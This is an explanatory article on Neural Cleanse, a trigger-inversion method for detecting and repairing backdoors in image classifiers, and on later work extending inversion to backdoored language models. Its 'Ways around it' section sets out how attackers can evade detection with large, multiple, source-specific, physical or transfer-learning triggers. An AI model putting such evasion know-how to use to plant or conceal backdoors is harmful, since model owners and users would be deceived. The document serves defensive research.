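*Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, lets the owner of an image classifier check it for a backdoor. The owner needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the attacker's doctored images. The defences that other researchers had tested by then assumed the owner already knew the model had a backdoor.

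### Two failed attempts

*Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Neural Cleanse, describes two approaches the group tried first. Both looked for the backdoor inside the network.

The researchers expected the neurons behind a backdoor to be inactive on ordinary images. They ranked the neurons in a late layer by average activity and switched off the least active ones. In a model for recognizing traffic signs, they switched off 78.1% of the layer's neurons. Accuracy fell to 60.4%, but the trigger still worked more than 82.3% of the time, so the same neurons probably handled both ordinary images and the trigger. A defender who didn't know whether there was a backdoor would also have had no way to tell when to stop.

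The other attempt looked at the connections between neurons. Training on a mixture of clean and triggered images should leave each connection's strength balanced between the two. The researchers calculated which connections would change most if training continued on clean images alone, and expected these to lead to the target label. This worked for handwritten digits but not for traffic signs, where the connections led to various other labels. Yao's explanation is that the traffic sign backdoor worked by lowering the scores of the other labels, and that real training rarely reaches a perfect balance, so some connections would stand out even in a clean model.

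### How the method works

Neural Cleanse measures how much an image has to change to get a different label, rather than examining the neurons. Making a clean model label every stop, speed limit and yield sign as "no entry" takes a large change. If "no entry" is the target label of a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that works on every image therefore can't be larger than the trigger, which the attacker has probably kept small to avoid notice.

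The method searches for this smallest change for each label in turn. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{ijc}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ijc}+m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ijc}$$

For a label $y_t$, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

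$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the model, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y_t$. The second term is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ balances how well the trigger works against how small it is. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with the label $y_t$.

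The last step is to check whether any label's trigger is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a label with trigger size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

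Suppose a model has ten labels. Nine have triggers of 58, 59, 60, and so on to 66 pixels, and the tenth has a trigger of 12. The median is 61.5 and the MAD is 2.5. The tenth label is 49.5 below the median, so its index is 49.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 13.4, and the method flags it. The label with the 58-pixel trigger has an index of about 0.9.

### What it found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four of the backdoored models with BadNets, using a white square that covered 1 or 2% of the image as the trigger. These models recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, PubFig and YouTube Face. The other two were face recognition models from the inventors of *Trojan Attack*, which adds a backdoor to a finished model without the original training data. Its triggers are designed to excite particular neurons, and in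 these models they covered 7% of the image.

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label every time, but it wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in a Trojan model.

The YouTube Face model had 1,283 labels, so the method had many chances to flag a clean label by mistake. If the trigger sizes had followed a bell curve, about 29 clean labels would have fallen below the threshold by chance. But chance may not fully explain the false flags, since the clean version of the same model had no flagged labels. Wang and colleagues considered the false flags harmless because these labels were easier to attack than the rest, and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

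The search also gave an idea of what the attacker's trigger looked like. In the BadNets models, it found patterns similar to the trigger in the same corner of the image. In the Trojan models, it found much smaller patterns in different places. One covered about 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, but had much the same effect.

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds to check each label in the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours in all on one graphics card. The most complex models could take up to 17 days. A shortcut reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. It still found the target label but wrongly flagged nine others.

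### Three repairs

Once the search has recovered a trigger, the owner can use it to protect or repair the model. The quickest option is to filter out any image that strongly activates the neurons associated with the trigger. When Wang and colleagues set the filter so that it wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of images with the trigger in each BadNets model, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

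Pruning switches those neurons off permanently. In the BadNets models, it reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points, but only after the researchers had found the right layer to prune. Pruning a different layer of the YouTube Face model reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. In one Trojan model, pruning 30% of the neurons in a layer largely disabled the recovered trigger, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

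The best repair was unlearning, in which the owner briefly retrains the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels. For most models, the researchers used a tenth of the original training images and put the trigger on a fifth of those.

| Backdoored model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
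| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan, square trigger | 99.90% | 3.70% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
| Trojan, watermark trigger | 97.60% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

Removing the backdoor from the BadNets models required the recovered trigger, since retraining on clean images alone left the attack working more than 93% of the time. For the Trojan models, clean images were nearly enough, probably because the attack depended on a few neurons that any retraining would disturb.

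These tests used the original training images, which someone who has downloaded a model may not have. The success rates also apply only to the known trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarize a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. They still describe the problem of completely removing a backdoor without harming the model as unsolved.

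### Ways around it

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, the target label being unusual, and the trigger working on every kind of image. An attacker can try to violate each assumption, and Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing so.

Large triggers could escape detection. In the traffic sign model, the target label no longer stood out once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. When a model has more labels, it generally takes larger changes to make it confuse one clean label with another, so larger triggers can still be detected.

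An attacker could also give many labels their own triggers, so that no single label was an outlier. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels had a backdoor. The search still recovered the triggers, and a cautious owner could look at them or run the repair on every label. Putting nine triggers on the same label was less effective, because three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

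Some triggers work only on certain source labels. For example, a trigger might make a model classify stop signs, but no other signs, as speed limits. Finding such a trigger requires a different search, in which the owner checks every pair of labels. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor this way in the digit model, which has only ten labels. At the speed of the original search, checking every pair in the YouTube Face model would take about nine months. They suggested a faster algorithm but left a detailed evaluation of it to later work.

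Neural Cleanse did worse when the triggers were physical objects. Yao trained face recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers and used things they wore as triggers. Neural Cleanse detected only one of the six backdoors, the one triggered by a tattoo outline. It missed those triggered by a filled-in tattoo, a sticker, dots on the face, a bandana and sunglasses. According to Yao, the outline changed the image least and the other triggers were too large to detect. The small number of labels may have made detection harder, given the earlier results on trigger size. Three other defences also did badly.

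The bandana backdoor could make the model's owner suspicious, because more than half of 26 other accessories, including hats and headbands, set it off at least half the time.

Yao also describes a backdoor for transfer learning that can escape a check of the Teacher. The attacker plants it in the Teacher for a target label the Teacher doesn't yet have, such as the name of a future customer's employee. It becomes active when the customer trains a Student with that label. Neural Cleanse examines labels one at a time, so it has no target label to find in the Teacher. Yao tested four defences, but only one was effective, and it could reduce accuracy.

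### How the method compares now

By 2020 Neural Cleanse had become a standard baseline for new defences, according to Yao, and part of an open-source security toolbox led by IBM. Its general approach, now called *trigger inversion*, is still in use. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's detection contests, especially as models grew larger.

The contests scored detectors by how likely they were to rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Trigger inversion methods from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in four rounds on image classifiers. These methods were later and more elaborate than Neural Cleanse, so their scores don't show how well it would have done. Reese and colleagues also list some familiar limits, including heavy computation and the assumption that triggers are small and consistent.

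*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse more directly, on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse keeps adjusting $\lambda$ until the trigger works, so it found a trigger with a success rate of about 99% for every label, whether or not the label had a backdoor. The success rate therefore couldn't reveal the backdoor. The mask sizes were more informative, because against four kinds of attack, the target label's mask was smaller than the others by about 13,000 to 20,000 pixels on average. But clean models also had a gap of about 7,500 pixels, so the right threshold may be hard to choose.

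Neural Cleanse also needs access to the model's internals to calculate how to improve each candidate trigger. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARCGEN* that a customer of a cloud service usually sees only the model's outputs.

Wang and colleagues said the main open question about their method was whether it could be used beyond images, and the original search doesn't work directly on language models. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it can't make a word slightly more like another and still have a valid input. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) also note how many triggers are possible. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With about 30,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. Some words are also naturally associated with a particular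 answer, so they can look like triggers when they aren't.

Li and colleagues instead build a trigger one token at a time from a short list of promising starts. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also searches over whole tokens and was much better than older methods at recovering the phrase "Tell me seriously" from backdoored models. Its tests used fairly small language models on text classification, which is closer to Wang's original problem than open-ended text generation is.

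For chatbots, the Purdue team in TrojAI developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of that output and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow, as it would if an attacker had trained it to repeat a fixed sentence. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older search methods.

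This is strong evidence that a form of inversion can work on language models, but these backdoors all had a fixed output. Reese and colleagues consider language models an unsolved problem because a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Neural Cleanse's basic idea of looking for a suspiciously easy way to produce a result has carried over to language models, but its algorithm and its measure of size have not.

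### Trapdoors and deepfakes

Shan and colleagues, including Wang, defended against adversarial inputs with something very like a backdoor, which they called a *trapdoor*. For each label that needs protection, the owner trains a hidden pattern into the model and records how the neurons respond to it. An attacker looking for a small change to an image that produces that label will tend to find the shortcut created by the pattern. The resulting image activates the neurons similarly to the pattern, so the owner can recognize and reject it.

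The security researcher Nicholas Carlini defeated the basic version in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), cutting its detection rate to 0%. In response, Shan and colleagues revised the defence before publishing it at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security that year. Carlini's result shows that the planted shortcut alone was not enough to catch a determined attacker, though it does not directly apply to the revised version.

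Wang's last two known papers, both with Pu and colleagues, are about detecting deepfakes. *NoiseScope* looks for the faint noise patterns that image generators leave in their pictures, similar to those left by cameras. It doesn't need to be trained on known fakes, which is useful when a new generator appears. Its best F-score across 11 datasets was 99.68%.

*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* was a measurement study of the kind Wang had done as a student. The researchers collected 1,869 deepfake videos from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili, then ran existing detectors on them. They concluded that the detectors were not ready for real-world use, although some had done well on videos that researchers had made for testing.
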